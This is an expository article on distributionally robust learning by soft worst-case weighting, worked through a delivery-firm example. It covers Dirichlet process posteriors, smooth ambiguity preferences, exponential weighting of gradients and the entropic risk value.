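# Distributionally robust learning by soft worst-case weighting

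## What does it mean to be uncertain about the data distribution?

Distributionally robust learning is a family of methods in machine learning and statistics for fitting a model when the distribution of the data is uncertain. Ordinary training fits the model to one sample, whereas robust methods look for parameters that perform acceptably under many distributions that could plausibly have produced that sample. The older approach guards against the single worst distribution in some set. Soft worst-case weighting is less extreme. It draws many plausible distributions, computes the model's expected loss under each, and gives those with higher loss more influence on training. Bariletto and Ho (2024) built such a method in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* by combining a Bayesian model of the unknown distribution with a theory of cautious choice from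 economics.

### Loss, risk and a small example

Suppose a delivery firm wants to predict journey times from distances using a single number θ, the pace in minutes per kilometre. A data point is a pair ξ = (x, y) of distance and time. The firm has records of twenty trips. Sixteen are city trips of 1 km that took 2 minutes, and four are ring-road trips of 2 km that also took 2 minutes. The city trips fit θ = 2 exactly and the ring-road trips fit θ = 1 exactly, so any θ in between is a compromise.

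The loss h(θ, ξ) measures how badly θ fits one data point. With squared error it is (y − θx)², which is (2 − θ)² for a city trip and 4(1 − θ)² for a ring-road trip. Classification has the same structure with a different h. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) uses the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y·r_θ(x))), where the label y is 1 or −1 and r_θ can be a neural network.

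The risk R_p(θ) is the expected loss when data come from distribution p. With only two kinds of trip, p boils down to one number, the share w of ring-road trips:

R_w(θ) = (1 − w)(2 − θ)² + 4w(1 − θ)²

The firm wants to minimise this at the true share, which it does not know. Empirical risk minimisation instead uses the empirical distribution, p_emp, which puts probability 1/n on each of the n observed points. Here that gives w = 0.2, and the empirical risk reaches its minimum of 0.40 at θ = 1.5.

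For twenty trips this is a pencil-and-paper calculation. For a neural network and millions of data points, practitioners use stochastic gradient descent. They pick one data point at random, compute the gradient of its loss alone, and take a small step of size γ against it:

θ_new = θ − γ ∇h(θ, ξ_i)

At θ = 1.5 the gradient is −1 for a city trip and +4 for a ring-road trip, so a step based on a single trip always moves θ. But the average gradient is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0, which is the gradient of the empirical risk at its minimum. A random vector whose expectation equals the gradient of the objective is called an unbiased gradient estimate. The gradient for a randomly drawn trip is unbiased here because the empirical risk is a plain average of losses. If the objective applies a curved function to that average, sampling one trip no longer automatically gives an unbiased estimate.

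### What twenty observations leave open

The weak point in the firm's calculation is w = 0.2, because it comes from only twenty trips. If ring-road trips really make up 30 per cent of the firm's journeys, about 24 per cent of all samples of twenty will contain four or fewer of them. The standard deviation of the observed share is √(0.3 × 0.7/20), or about 0.10, so a share of 0.4 would have been about as likely as 0.2. With 2,000 trips the standard deviation would be about 0.01, and the firm would have little reason to doubt its estimate.

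Luck also pushes in a particular direction. For any θ fixed in advance, the empirical risk equals the true risk on average. But the firm picks θ after looking at the sample, and so picks a value that this sample happens to flatter. In symbols, with p_* for the true distribution:

E[min_θ R_emp(θ)] ≤ min_θ E[R_emp(θ)] = min_θ R_{p_*}(θ)

This optimistic bias is called the optimizer's curse, and *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) ties it closely to overfitting in machine learning. With a true share of 0.3, the lowest risk the firm could achieve is 0.442, but the minimised empirical risk averages 0.416 over samples of twenty. The firm's own sample is more misleading, with an empirical risk of 0.40 for θ = 1.5 when the true risk is 0.475. One parameter leaves fairly little room for this bias, but a flexible model leaves much more, which is why bounds on the gap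 between empirical and true risk usually involve some measure of the model's complexity.

### Sampling error and shift are different problems

Now suppose the firm opens a depot outside town and ring-road trips become 60 per cent of its work. The risk of θ = 1.5 rises to 0.70, whereas a pace of about θ = 1.14 would have a risk of 0.34. More records from the old depot would not have prevented this increase.

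Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, split the error of a sample average into two parts along these lines. For the share of ring-road trips the split is

0.2 − 0.6 = (0.2 − 0.3) + (0.3 − 0.6)

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n. The second is the difference between the distribution that produced the data and the one the firm cares about, and its size does not depend on n. Jeong and Rothenhäusler model this difference as random and symmetric because, they argue, small faults in data collection are not adversarial. Under their model, the same factor δ² multiplies the usual variance of every sample mean. They focus on the case where the two errors are of similar size, but a new depot changes the distribution much more than that.

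People easily confuse overfitting and shift with a third problem, contamination. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by timing: overfitting and shift do their damage after the learner has chosen θ, while contamination corrupts the data beforehand. If a faulty clock recorded some of the twenty trips, the sensible response is to discount the odd records. Classical robust statistics does this by choosing the most favourable of the clean distributions that might underlie the contaminated data, whereas distributionally robust methods prepare for unfavourable distributions.

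### A worst case over a set

One response to an unknown distribution is to write down a set of distributions that the learner considers possible, the ambiguity set, and choose the θ whose largest risk over that set is smallest. This is the basic form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO):

min_θ max_{p in the set} R_p(θ)

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann trace the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Early ambiguity sets, the sets of distributions considered possible, contained every distribution with a few given moments like these. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include implausible ones no matter how much data is collected. Later work mostly uses a ball, which contains every distribution within some radius of the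 empirical one.

A common way to measure the radius is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of mass times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. City and ring-road trips differ by 1 km in length and take the same time, so shifting a fifth of the mass from one to the other gives a distance of 0.2. If the firm considers only these two kinds of trip, a ball of radius 0.2 around its data covers every share from 0 to 0.4. Over that range, the worst risk of θ = 1.5 is 0.55. The min-max choice is θ = 4/3, where both kinds of trip have a loss of 0.444, so the share doesn't affect the risk. This choice has a slightly higher empirical risk, 0.444 against 0.40. A radius of 0.05 would move θ only from 1.5 to about 1.43.

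*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) sets out the simple guarantee that makes the method appealing: if the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, the risk on new data cannot exceed the worst-case value. For the firm, the risk is at most 0.444 for any true share up to 0.4. The guarantee therefore depends on choosing a radius large enough for the set to contain the true distribution.

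Theory gives limited help in choosing the radius under distribution shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing guarantees need the radius to go to zero as n grows. Under that condition, DRO protects against overfitting rather than shift, because a ball that shrinks onto the training distribution eventually excludes any fixed shift. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) makes a similar criticism of what the word "robust" usually covers. Li and colleagues derive bounds that keep the radius fixed. For empirical risk minimisation, the bound on excess loss in deployment grows in proportion to the distance between the training and deployment distributions. The bound for DRO replaces that distance with the one from the deployment distribution to the nearest member of the set, and adds a penalty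 that rises with the radius. Setting the radius well requires some knowledge of the size or direction of the shift, which the training sample does not contain.

The worst-case approach has a foundation in decision theory. Economists use "ambiguity" for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even though the unknown urn may offer equal or better odds. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this caution. Their decision-maker judges each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions.

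Their rule is called maximin because economists maximise utility. Machine learning minimises loss, and the same rule becomes min-max. Writing utility as u = −h,

max_θ min_p E_p[u(θ, ξ)] = −min_θ max_p R_p(θ)

Both names refer to the same attitude, and the same θ solves both problems. Changing the sign also turns the concave functions in the economics papers into convex ones.

### A posterior over distributions

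An ambiguity set either includes a distribution or excludes it. With a radius of 0.2, it includes a share of 0.40 but excludes 0.41. The other standard response, the Bayesian one, is to put a prior on the candidate distributions and update it on the data to get a posterior Q, which makes some candidates more probable than others. Bayesian methods usually put the prior on θ. Bariletto and Ho instead put it on the data distribution p and optimise θ as an ordinary variable, so θ can be the weights of a neural network and doesn't have to define a probability model of the data.

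In *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*, Ferguson (1973) wanted a prior that covered a broad range of distributions and still gave a posterior simple enough to work with. Ferguson observed that each aim makes the other harder to achieve, and proposed the Dirichlet process as a solution. Its centre p_0 is the prior guess at the distribution, and its concentration α > 0 measures confidence in that guess.

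The definition works by cutting the data space into finitely many pieces. Take any partition A_1, …, A_k. A random distribution p follows the Dirichlet process DP(α, p_0) if, for every such partition,

(p(A_1), …, p(A_k)) ~ Dirichlet(α p_0(A_1), …, α p_0(A_k))

The Dirichlet distribution on the right generates k non-negative numbers that add up to one, with a density proportional to the product over j of p(A_j)^(a_j − 1), where a_j = α p_0(A_j). p(A) has mean p_0(A) and variance p_0(A)(1 − p_0(A))/(α + 1), so a larger α keeps p closer to the guess p_0.

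Updating is a matter of counting. If n_j observations fall in A_j, their likelihood contributes a factor p(A_j)^(n_j), and multiplying it into the density just adds n_j to the j-th parameter. As Teh, in *Dirichlet Process*, explains, this holds for every partition, so the posterior must be another Dirichlet process:

Q = DP(α + n, (α p_0 + n p_emp)/(α + n))

The total concentration is η = α + n. Ferguson read the prior's total mass as faith in the guess "in units of numbers of observations", and the formula bears that out. With n = 20 and α = 5, η is 25. The prior guess gets a weight of 5/25 = 0.2 in the new centre, the data get 0.8, and each single observation gets 0.04. (In a recent application to reinforcement learning, Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, prints the prior's expected weight as (α + 1)/(α + 1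 + n), or 0.23 for these numbers. That contradicts the posterior formula in the same paper. The correct expression is α/(α + n).)

Suppose the firm's prior guess was an even split between city and ring-road trips. With two pieces, the Dirichlet distribution reduces to a Beta distribution, and the prior on the ring-road share w is Beta(2.5, 2.5). Adding 4 ring-road and 16 city trips gives Beta(6.5, 18.5), which has a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.086, down from 0.20 before the data. The probability that the share exceeds 0.4 is about 6 per cent. The risk of θ = 1.5 depends on w, so it is also random, with a mean of 0.445 and a standard deviation of about 0.065. Bariletto and Ho's smooth criterion is the average of a convex function of that random risk.

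The two responses can also be combined. In *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets*, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024) use a posterior over a model's parameters to shape an ambiguity set, then take the worst case over that set. The Dirichlet process is also used for problems other than robustness. For instance, *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* (2026) puts one on the data distribution to choose who should receive a treatment.

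Every distribution the process generates is discrete, even when p_0 is smooth, so data drawn from it will eventually contain exact repeats. Ferguson listed this as a disadvantage, though it does little harm when the aim is to average a loss. The choice of p_0 matters more. As α goes to zero, the posterior only reweights points already in the sample, and a kind of trip the firm has never recorded gets no probability. With α = 5 and a p_0 that gives a tenth of its mass to motorway trips, their expected share after twenty trips without one would be 0.1 × 5/25 = 0.02.

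A posterior also doesn't deal with shift by itself. The model assumes that the observations come independently from p and that the firm will face the same p in future. After twenty trips, the probability of a ring-road share above 0.6 is a few in ten thousand. After 2,000 trips in the same proportions, the standard deviation of the share is 0.009, and Q gives almost no probability to a share as high as the new depot's 60 per cent. The firm could build its plans for the depot into p_0, but by then the weight on p_0 is 5/2,005, about a quarter of one per cent.

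## Why does plain averaging not protect, and what does a convex transformation add?

Under the delivery firm's posterior Q, the risk of θ = 1.5 has a mean of 0.445 and a standard deviation of about 0.065. The standard Bayesian recipe is to average the risk over Q and choose the θ with the lowest average. The standard deviation doesn't affect this choice, so the learner is no more careful when Q is wide than when it is narrow.

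### Averaging leaves a single distribution

For any set A of data points, let p̄(A) = ∫ p(A) Q(dp) be the average probability that the candidate distributions give to A. This p̄ is the predictive distribution, a single mixture of all the candidates. Averaging the risk over Q gives exactly the risk under p̄:

E_{p~Q}[R_p(θ)] = ∫∫ h(θ, ξ) p(dξ) Q(dp) = ∫ h(θ, ξ) p̄(dξ) = R_p̄(θ)

Only the middle equality needs a proof. If the loss is 1 on some set A and 0 elsewhere, then R_p(θ) = p(A), and the equality is the definition of p̄. Expectations are linear, so the equality also holds for any loss that takes finitely many values. Every non-negative loss is the limit of an increasing sequence of such functions, so the equality holds for it too, by monotone convergence.

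The firm's posterior for the share of ring-road trips is Beta(6.5, 18.5), with mean 0.26. Its average risk is therefore R_0.26(θ), which is lowest at θ = 1.416. Two firms with very different beliefs would minimise the same average risk and choose the same θ. The first is certain that the share is 0.26, and the second sees a 26 per cent chance that all its trips will be ring-road trips and a 74 per cent chance that none will. The first faces a risk of 0.43, while the second faces either 0.34 or 0.69.

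The same argument applies to each component of the gradient, so E_{p~Q}[∇R_p(θ)] = ∇R_p̄(θ). Drawing a thousand distributions from Q and averaging their gradients therefore amounts to training on the single mixture p̄, but takes more work.

There is a case for calling the plain average robust anyway. *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (2022) points out that its minimiser keeps the risk below a chosen level L with at least a certain probability under Q. For non-negative losses, a bound of this kind follows from Markov's inequality:

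Q(R_p(θ) ≥ L) ≤ R_p̄(θ)/L

The inequality is true but weak. At θ = 1.416 the firm's average risk is 0.432, so the inequality allows a chance of up to 60 per cent that the risk is 0.72 or more, even though no share of ring-road trips can raise it above 0.69. The bound also uses only the average risk, so it is the same for all three firms.

### What the average does do

With a Dirichlet process posterior, the predictive distribution is a weighted mixture of the data and the prior guess p_0. The plain average then becomes

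E_{p~Q}[R_p(θ)] = n/(α + n) · R_emp(θ) + α/(α + n) · R_{p_0}(θ)

This is regularised empirical risk, the usual objective plus a term that pulls θ towards the value that minimises expected loss under p_0. For the firm, the records get weight 0.8 and p_0 gets 0.2, and the even split in p_0 pulls θ from 1.5 towards 1.2. Adding five imaginary trips to the records, half city and half ring-road, would have the same effect. *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* accordingly treats p_0 as a source of perturbed examples for data augmentation. *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* (2023) describes a more general version, in which the analyst sets the weight on p_0 directly instead of using α/(α + n).

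Bariletto and Ho note that mixing in R_{p_0}, which doesn't depend on the sample, makes the objective vary less from one sample to the next. With a weight of 0.8 on the data, the sampling variance falls to 0.64 of its original value. The mixing also adds some bias, which fades as n grows and is small if p_0 was a good guess.

So plain averaging can improve a model, but the improvement comes from p_0, not from caution. As α goes to zero, the posterior for the share becomes Beta(4, 16). Its standard deviation is 0.087, so the firm is about as uncertain as before, but the average becomes the empirical risk again and the answer returns to θ = 1.5.

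### Ridge regression, and why the LASSO is different

One choice of p_0 reproduces a very familiar method. Suppose the model predicts y by θᵀx, with squared error as the loss, and let p_0 make y and every feature independent standard normal variables. Under p_0 the error y − θᵀx is normal with mean zero. Its variance is 1 from y plus θ_j² from each feature, so

R_{p_0}(θ) = 1 + ‖θ‖²

Putting this into the average, multiplying by (α + n)/n and dropping the constant gives

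min_θ R_emp(θ) + (α/n)‖θ‖²

This is ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, with a penalty of strength α/n. The reason is easy to see: under p_0 the features carry no information about y, so any non-zero coefficient only adds noise. The usual Bayesian account of ridge reaches the same penalty by putting a normal prior on θ and taking the most probable value. With n = 20 and α = 5 the penalty is 0.25‖θ‖², and it would move the firm's θ from 1.5 to about 1.30. (The firm would be unwise to use it, because half of the imaginary distances would be negative. A standard normal centre suits data that the analyst has already centred and scaled.)

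Bariletto and Ho give a similar result for the LASSO, which penalises the sum of |θ_j| and sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They give feature j a variance of 1/|θ_j| under p_0, so it contributes θ_j²/|θ_j| = |θ_j| to the error variance, which is its term in the LASSO penalty.

The algebra is right, but this p_0 depends on θ, the very thing the learner is optimising. A prior has to stay put while θ varies. Nor could a cleverer choice fix this, because for any fixed p_0 with finite second moments,

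R_{p_0}(θ) = E[y²] − 2θᵀE[xy] + θᵀE[xxᵀ]θ

This is quadratic in θ, unlike the LASSO penalty, which is a sum of absolute values. The variance 1/|θ_j| is also infinite at θ_j = 0, where the LASSO puts many of its coefficients. So of the two, only ridge is a plain Bayesian average. Bariletto and colleagues included only the ridge case when they restated the proposition in 2025.

### Paying for spread

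A second thought experiment of Ellsberg's shows that people do care about spread. An urn contains red, black and yellow balls. A third are red, and nobody knows how the rest divide between black and yellow. Many people prefer the bets with known odds, choosing red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Let b be the average probability a person assigns to black. If they simply average, the first choice means that b < 1/3. The second means that b > 1/3, because "black or yellow" has probability 2/3 and "red or yellow" has average probability 1 − b. No belief about the urn satisfies both, so nobody who simply averages can make both choices.

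Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, dealt with this by transforming each expected utility before averaging. Written for losses, and with the posterior Q as the belief, their model is the smooth criterion that Bariletto and Ho minimise:

V(θ) = ∫ φ(R_p(θ)) Q(dp)

where φ is increasing and convex. If φ is a straight line, V is the plain average again.

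Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji explain where φ comes from in the April 2003 working version of their paper. In their model, a person has one utility function for lotteries with known odds and another for bets on which distribution is right. A consistency axiom links the two by requiring the person to value any option the same as a bet that pays, for each distribution, the sure amount they would accept in place of the option under that distribution. φ then converts one utility into the other. It bends in the cautious direction exactly when the person dislikes not knowing the distribution more than they dislike a lottery with known odds.

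The model has an advantage over an ambiguity set because V represents the learner's beliefs and caution separately, with Q for the beliefs and φ for the caution. A large ambiguity set can mean either that the learner knows little or that it is very cautious, and the set alone doesn't show which.

Economists have debated whether this separation is justified. Denti and Pomatto recount in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* that Larry Epstein objected in 2010 to the assumption that people treat bets on which distribution is correct as ordinary expected-utility bets, because aversion to ambiguity should be strongest for those bets. There were also doubts about whether φ and the beliefs could be recovered from a person's choices. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that Epstein's thought experiments posed no difficulty for their model. Denti and Pomatto later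 derived the model from different axioms and showed that choices do identify both φ and the beliefs if enough observations would eventually reveal the true distribution, as a long run of independent draws does.

Most of this dispute matters less in machine learning, because the analyst specifies Q and φ rather than inferring them from choices. But the axioms only describe how a consistent and cautious person would choose, so they give no reason to expect lower risk on new data.

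The effect of φ is easiest to see with two equally likely distributions. Suppose θ_1 has risks of 0.4 and 0.6 under them, and θ_2 has risks of 0.1 and 0.9. Both average 0.5, so the plain average cannot separate them. Bariletto and Ho use the exponential form

φ(t) = β exp(t/β) − β

where the temperature β sets the degree of caution: a small β approaches the worst case, and a large one the plain average. At β = 1, V is 0.657 for θ_1 and 0.782 for θ_2, so θ_1 is the better choice. This is Jensen's inequality at work. On a convex curve the extra cost of going from 0.6 to 0.9 is larger than the saving from going from 0.4 to 0.1. Both risks of θ_2 would have to fall by 0.073 before the two choices came out equal, or by 0.22 at β = 0.25.

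Averaging φ is only one way to penalise spread. In reinforcement learning, *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the unknown transition probabilities of an environment as random and scores each policy by a general risk measure of its random return. The paper mainly studies which of these measures still allow a solution by dynamic programming.

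### The weights in the gradient

The connection with training comes from differentiating V. By the chain rule,

∇V(θ) = E_{p~Q}[φ'(R_p(θ)) ∇R_p(θ)]

Each distribution contributes its ordinary gradient multiplied by φ'(R_p(θ)), the soft worst-case weight. Because φ is convex, its slope increases, so the weight is larger for distributions on which θ currently does worse. Bariletto and Ho describe the result as a "soft worst-case scenario" scheme. For the exponential form, the weight is exp(R_p(θ)/β).

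Take three equally likely distributions, A, B and C, on which the current θ has risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Dividing the weights by their sum gives each distribution's share of influence on the gradient:

| Distribution | Risk | Plain average | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

These shares can change the direction of a step. Suppose θ is a single number and the gradient of the risk is +1 under both A and B and −1 under C. The plain average is +0.33, so gradient descent lowers θ and increases the risk under C. At β = 1 the weighted gradient is only +0.03, because the contributions of A and B almost cancel that of C. At β = 0.25 it is −0.70, so gradient descent raises θ and reduces the risk under C.

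The raw weights do not add up to one, and in this example their average rises from 1.9 at β = 1 to 21 at β = 0.25. Lowering β therefore also makes the steps much longer unless the learner reduces the step size. If the loss is convex in θ, the optimiser still has a convex problem, because V is then convex too: an increasing convex function of a convex function is convex.

The weights also relate V to the plain average. Let θ̂ minimise V, and let Q̃ be the distribution obtained by multiplying the probability of each p under Q by φ'(R_p(θ̂)) and rescaling so that the total is one. Since ∇V is zero at θ̂, the average of ∇R_p(θ̂) under Q̃ is also zero. For a convex loss, this means that θ̂ minimises the plain average under Q̃. *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) similarly finds that an ambiguity-averse investor chooses as an ambiguity-neutral one with a distorted belief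 would. Because the weights depend on θ̂, Q̃ is determined together with θ̂.

For the delivery firm, risk near the optimum rises with the share of ring-road trips, so the weights tilt the posterior towards higher shares. At β = 0.1, the mean share rises from 0.26 to about 0.28 and θ moves from 1.416 to 1.39. At β = 1, the tilt is tiny and θ moves only to 1.413. More importantly, V now depends on how sure the firm is. If its posterior had the same mean but a tenth of the concentration, the plain average would still give 1.416, but V at β = 1 would give about 1.40.

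### How much aversion, and in what units?

The number that measures caution is φ''/φ', the coefficient of ambiguity aversion. (Economists put a minus sign in front because their φ is concave.) To see what it measures, suppose the risk of some θ has mean m and variance s² under Q. A second-order expansion gives an average of roughly φ(m) + ½φ''(m)s². A certain risk of m + c has a value of roughly φ(m) + φ'(m)c. The two are equal when

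c = ½ · (φ''(m)/φ'(m)) · s²

So one unit of variance counts as much as an increase in average risk of half the coefficient. For the exponential form, the coefficient is 1/β at every level of risk, so the spread counts as much as an increase of s²/(2β). In the comparison of θ_1 and θ_2, the variances are 0.01 and 0.16. For β = 1, the formula gives a difference of 0.075, close to the exact 0.073. For β = 0.25, it gives 0.30, while the exact value is 0.22, so the formula is inaccurate when β is small compared with the spread.

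The caution that V adds is proportional to s², so it disappears as the data accumulate and Q narrows. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find the same pattern with a different measure, the most that a small error in the posterior can change the expected cost. This sensitivity vanishes along with the posterior variance. They measure sensitivity to errors in the likelihood separately. For the firm with the new depot, a large sample of old trips would remove nearly all the caution in V but would not change the shift.

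Klibanoff and colleagues prove that, of two people with the same beliefs and utilities, one is more ambiguity averse exactly when their coefficient is everywhere at least as large as the other's. They also show that the coefficient is constant only if φ is exponential or a straight line. When the coefficient is constant, adding the same amount to every risk leaves the shares unchanged. In the three-distribution example, an exponential φ would give the same shares for risks of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 as for 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. With φ(t) = t², the coefficient is 1/t, so ambiguity aversion falls as risks grow, and the same increase in risks would reduce C's share from 0.59 to 0.43.

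Multiplying the loss has the opposite effect. If every risk is ten times larger, the shares under t² stay the same, but under the exponential at β = 1 the share of C jumps from 0.49 to over 0.99. For any scale factor c > 0,

β exp(cR/β) − β = c · [(β/c) exp(R/(β/c)) − β/c]

The right-hand side is c times the exponential φ with temperature β/c. Scaling the loss by c therefore has the same effect on the chosen θ as dividing β by c, so a value of β can be interpreted only if the units of the loss are known. If the firm recorded times in hours instead of minutes, its squared errors would shrink by a factor of 3,600, and β = 1 would be equivalent to β = 3,600 on the old scale.

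This affects how to read Bariletto and Ho's simulated experiments, which multiply the loss by 0.001 for numerical stability and set β = 1. They remark that the factor leaves the equivalence with ridge intact, which is correct for the plain average. For the exponential criterion, however, it is equivalent to setting β = 1,000 on the original loss. In their linear regression experiment, the true risk at the starting point θ = 0 is 11.25. Even if two sampled distributions had risks of 5 and 20 there, their weights would differ by only 1.5 per cent.

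## In what sense is the result a smoothed worst case?

The smooth criterion V doesn't look much like a worst case. For the three equally likely distributions A, B and C, with risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, V is 0.86 at β = 1, 5.1 at β = 0.25 and about 8 million at β = 0.05. The exponential inflates the risks, and a logarithm undoes the inflation. The result is the entropic value:

L_β(θ) = β log E_{p~Q}[exp(R_p(θ)/β)]

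It has the same units as the loss, and for the three risks it is about 0.62, 0.77 and 0.95. Since V = β E_Q[exp(R_p/β)] − β, the two are related by

L_β(θ) = β log(1 + V(θ)/β)

The right-hand side increases strictly with V, so the same θ minimises both. The gradient of L_β is the gradient of V divided by the average weight E_Q[exp(R_p/β)]. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the weights in the gradient of L_β add up to one, so lowering β no longer inflates the steps.

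### An adversary who pays to change the weights

Imagine an adversary who sees θ and replaces the posterior Q with another set of weights P over the same candidate distributions. The adversary wants the average risk under P to be high, but pays for moving away from Q. The price is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(P, Q) = E_P[log(dP/dQ)]

which for finitely many candidates is the sum of P_i log(P_i/Q_i). It is zero if P = Q and positive otherwise, by Jensen's inequality. The entropic value is exactly what the adversary can achieve:

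L_β(θ) = max over P of { E_P[R_p(θ)] − β KL(P, Q) }

To prove this, let Z = E_Q[exp(R_p/β)], and let P* be the posterior reweighted in proportion to exp(R_p/β), so that dP*/dQ = exp(R_p/β)/Z. For any P with a finite divergence from Q,

KL(P, Q) = E_P[log(dP/dP*)] + E_P[log(dP*/dQ)] = KL(P, P*) + E_P[R_p]/β − log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_P[R_p] − β KL(P, Q) = β log Z − β KL(P, P*)

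The term β log Z is the entropic value. The last term is never negative and is zero only at P = P*, so P* is the unique best choice. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) gives the same argument for a decision-maker who maximises utility. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) traces the identity to Gibbs's work on statistical physics, and *InFlow* (2026) uses it to plan seasonal energy storage.

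With β = 0.25 and the three risks, an adversary who keeps the weights equal gets the average risk, 0.567, with no penalty. Putting all the weight on C gives a risk of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.25 log 3 = 0.275, for a net value of 0.725. The adversary does best with weights of 0.03, 0.12 and 0.85 on A, B and C, which give a weighted average risk of 0.915 and a penalty of 0.149, for a net value of 0.766.

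Those weights are the shares of influence that the three distributions have in the gradient at β = 0.25. This is true in general, because differentiating the entropic value gives

∇L_β(θ) = E_{p~P*}[∇R_p(θ)]

At each gradient step, the learner therefore trains against the adversary's best reply to the current θ, which it computes from the exponential formula without a search.

The adversary can't give weight to distributions that Q rules out, and it can't alter the candidates. Hashidate studies a decision-maker who fears both wrong weights and wrong candidates, and assigns a separate penalty to each. The smooth criterion corresponds to an infinite penalty for altering a candidate.

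The adversary interpretation also adds no protection beyond what the convex φ already provides. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2008) shows that, in the basic setting for choice under uncertainty, a person who distrusts their probabilities in this way makes the same choices as one who trusts them but is more averse to risk. Likewise, a learner who distrusts Q and one who trusts it but dislikes variable risks can both minimise L_β, and they will then choose the same θ.

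### How close is it to the maximum?

Suppose there are finitely many candidates. Let r_max be the largest risk and q_max the weight that Q gives to the candidate with that risk. The average of exp(R_p/β) can't exceed exp(r_max/β), and it is at least the worst candidate's own contribution, q_max exp(r_max/β). Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

r_max − β log(1/q_max) ≤ L_β(θ) ≤ r_max

The lower bound is what the adversary gets by putting all the weight on the worst candidate. With three equally likely candidates, q_max is 1/3:

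| β | Lower bound | Entropic value | Largest risk | Adversary's weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | over 0.99 |

At β = 1 the lower bound is useless because the plain average, 0.567, is already higher. At β = 0.05 the bound matches the exact value to five decimal places. For N equally weighted candidates, the smoothed value is at most β log N below the maximum, or 5.7β for the 300 sampled distributions in Bariletto and Ho's regression experiment.

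The entropic value is smooth where the maximum has a corner. For the delivery firm, the larger of the two losses is (2 − θ)² when θ is just below 4/3 and 4(1 − θ)² when it is just above. The slope jumps from −1.33 to +2.67 as the worst kind of trip changes, so a learner following the maximum would keep stepping back and forth across the corner. The slope of L_β instead changes continuously as weight moves from one kind of trip to the other. For a single parameter, its second derivative is

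L_β'' = E_{P*}[R_p''] + (1/β) Var_{P*}(R_p')

Halving β halves the maximum possible gap. But where candidates with different gradients have nearly equal risks, it also roughly doubles the second term of the curvature, which contains a factor of 1/β, so the learner needs smaller steps.

### The two limits

Raising β makes every change of weights more expensive, so L_β can only fall. If all the risks lie in an interval of width K, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on exponential averages, gives

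E_Q[R_p] ≤ L_β(θ) ≤ E_Q[R_p] + K²/(8β)

The entropic value therefore approaches the plain average as β → ∞. At β = 10, the two differ by at most 0.008 for the three risks.

The limit as β → 0 needs more care when Q covers infinitely many distributions, because each one may have probability zero. Take instead a set A of candidates with positive probability, all with a risk of at least c. The adversary can confine the weights to A at a price of β log(1/Q(A)), so

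L_β(θ) ≥ c − β log(1/Q(A))

The penalty vanishes as β → 0, however small Q(A) is. The limit is therefore the highest level of risk that is possible under Q, and it doesn't otherwise depend on Q's probabilities. Bariletto and Ho so describe the limit as ordinary min-max DRO, with an ambiguity set that contains every mixture the adversary can form from the candidates.

### Why the full worst case is useless here

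For a Dirichlet process posterior, that ambiguity set is very large. The support of a distribution is the set of points whose neighbourhoods all have positive probability. Bariletto and Ho note that the posterior's support includes every distribution on the support of the predictive distribution p̄, including those concentrated on a single point.

To see why, take a small neighbourhood B of any point ξ in the support of p̄. Under Q, its probability p(B) follows a Beta distribution with parameters η p̄(B) and η(1 − p̄(B)), where η is the total concentration. Such a distribution gives positive probability to every interval between 0 and 1, including the one from 0.999 to 1. If the loss is continuous, a candidate that puts almost all its mass in B has a risk close to h(θ, ξ). No risk can exceed the largest loss, so

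lim_{β→0} L_β(θ) = sup over ξ in the support of p̄ of h(θ, ξ)

These candidates can be extremely improbable. With n = 20 and α = 5, a point that occurs once in the data has a predictive probability of 0.04, ignoring any contribution from p_0. Its probability under a random candidate follows a Beta(1, 24) distribution and exceeds 0.9 with probability 10⁻²⁴. The adversary can move all the weight to such candidates for a penalty of about 55β, which also vanishes as β → 0.

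More data doesn't bring the entropic value closer to the worst case. At θ = 1.5, the firm's largest loss is 1.0, for a ring-road trip. With β = 0.01, the entropic value is about 0.68 after twenty trips and 0.40 after 2,000 trips in the same proportions. As β → 0, it approaches 1.0 in both cases.

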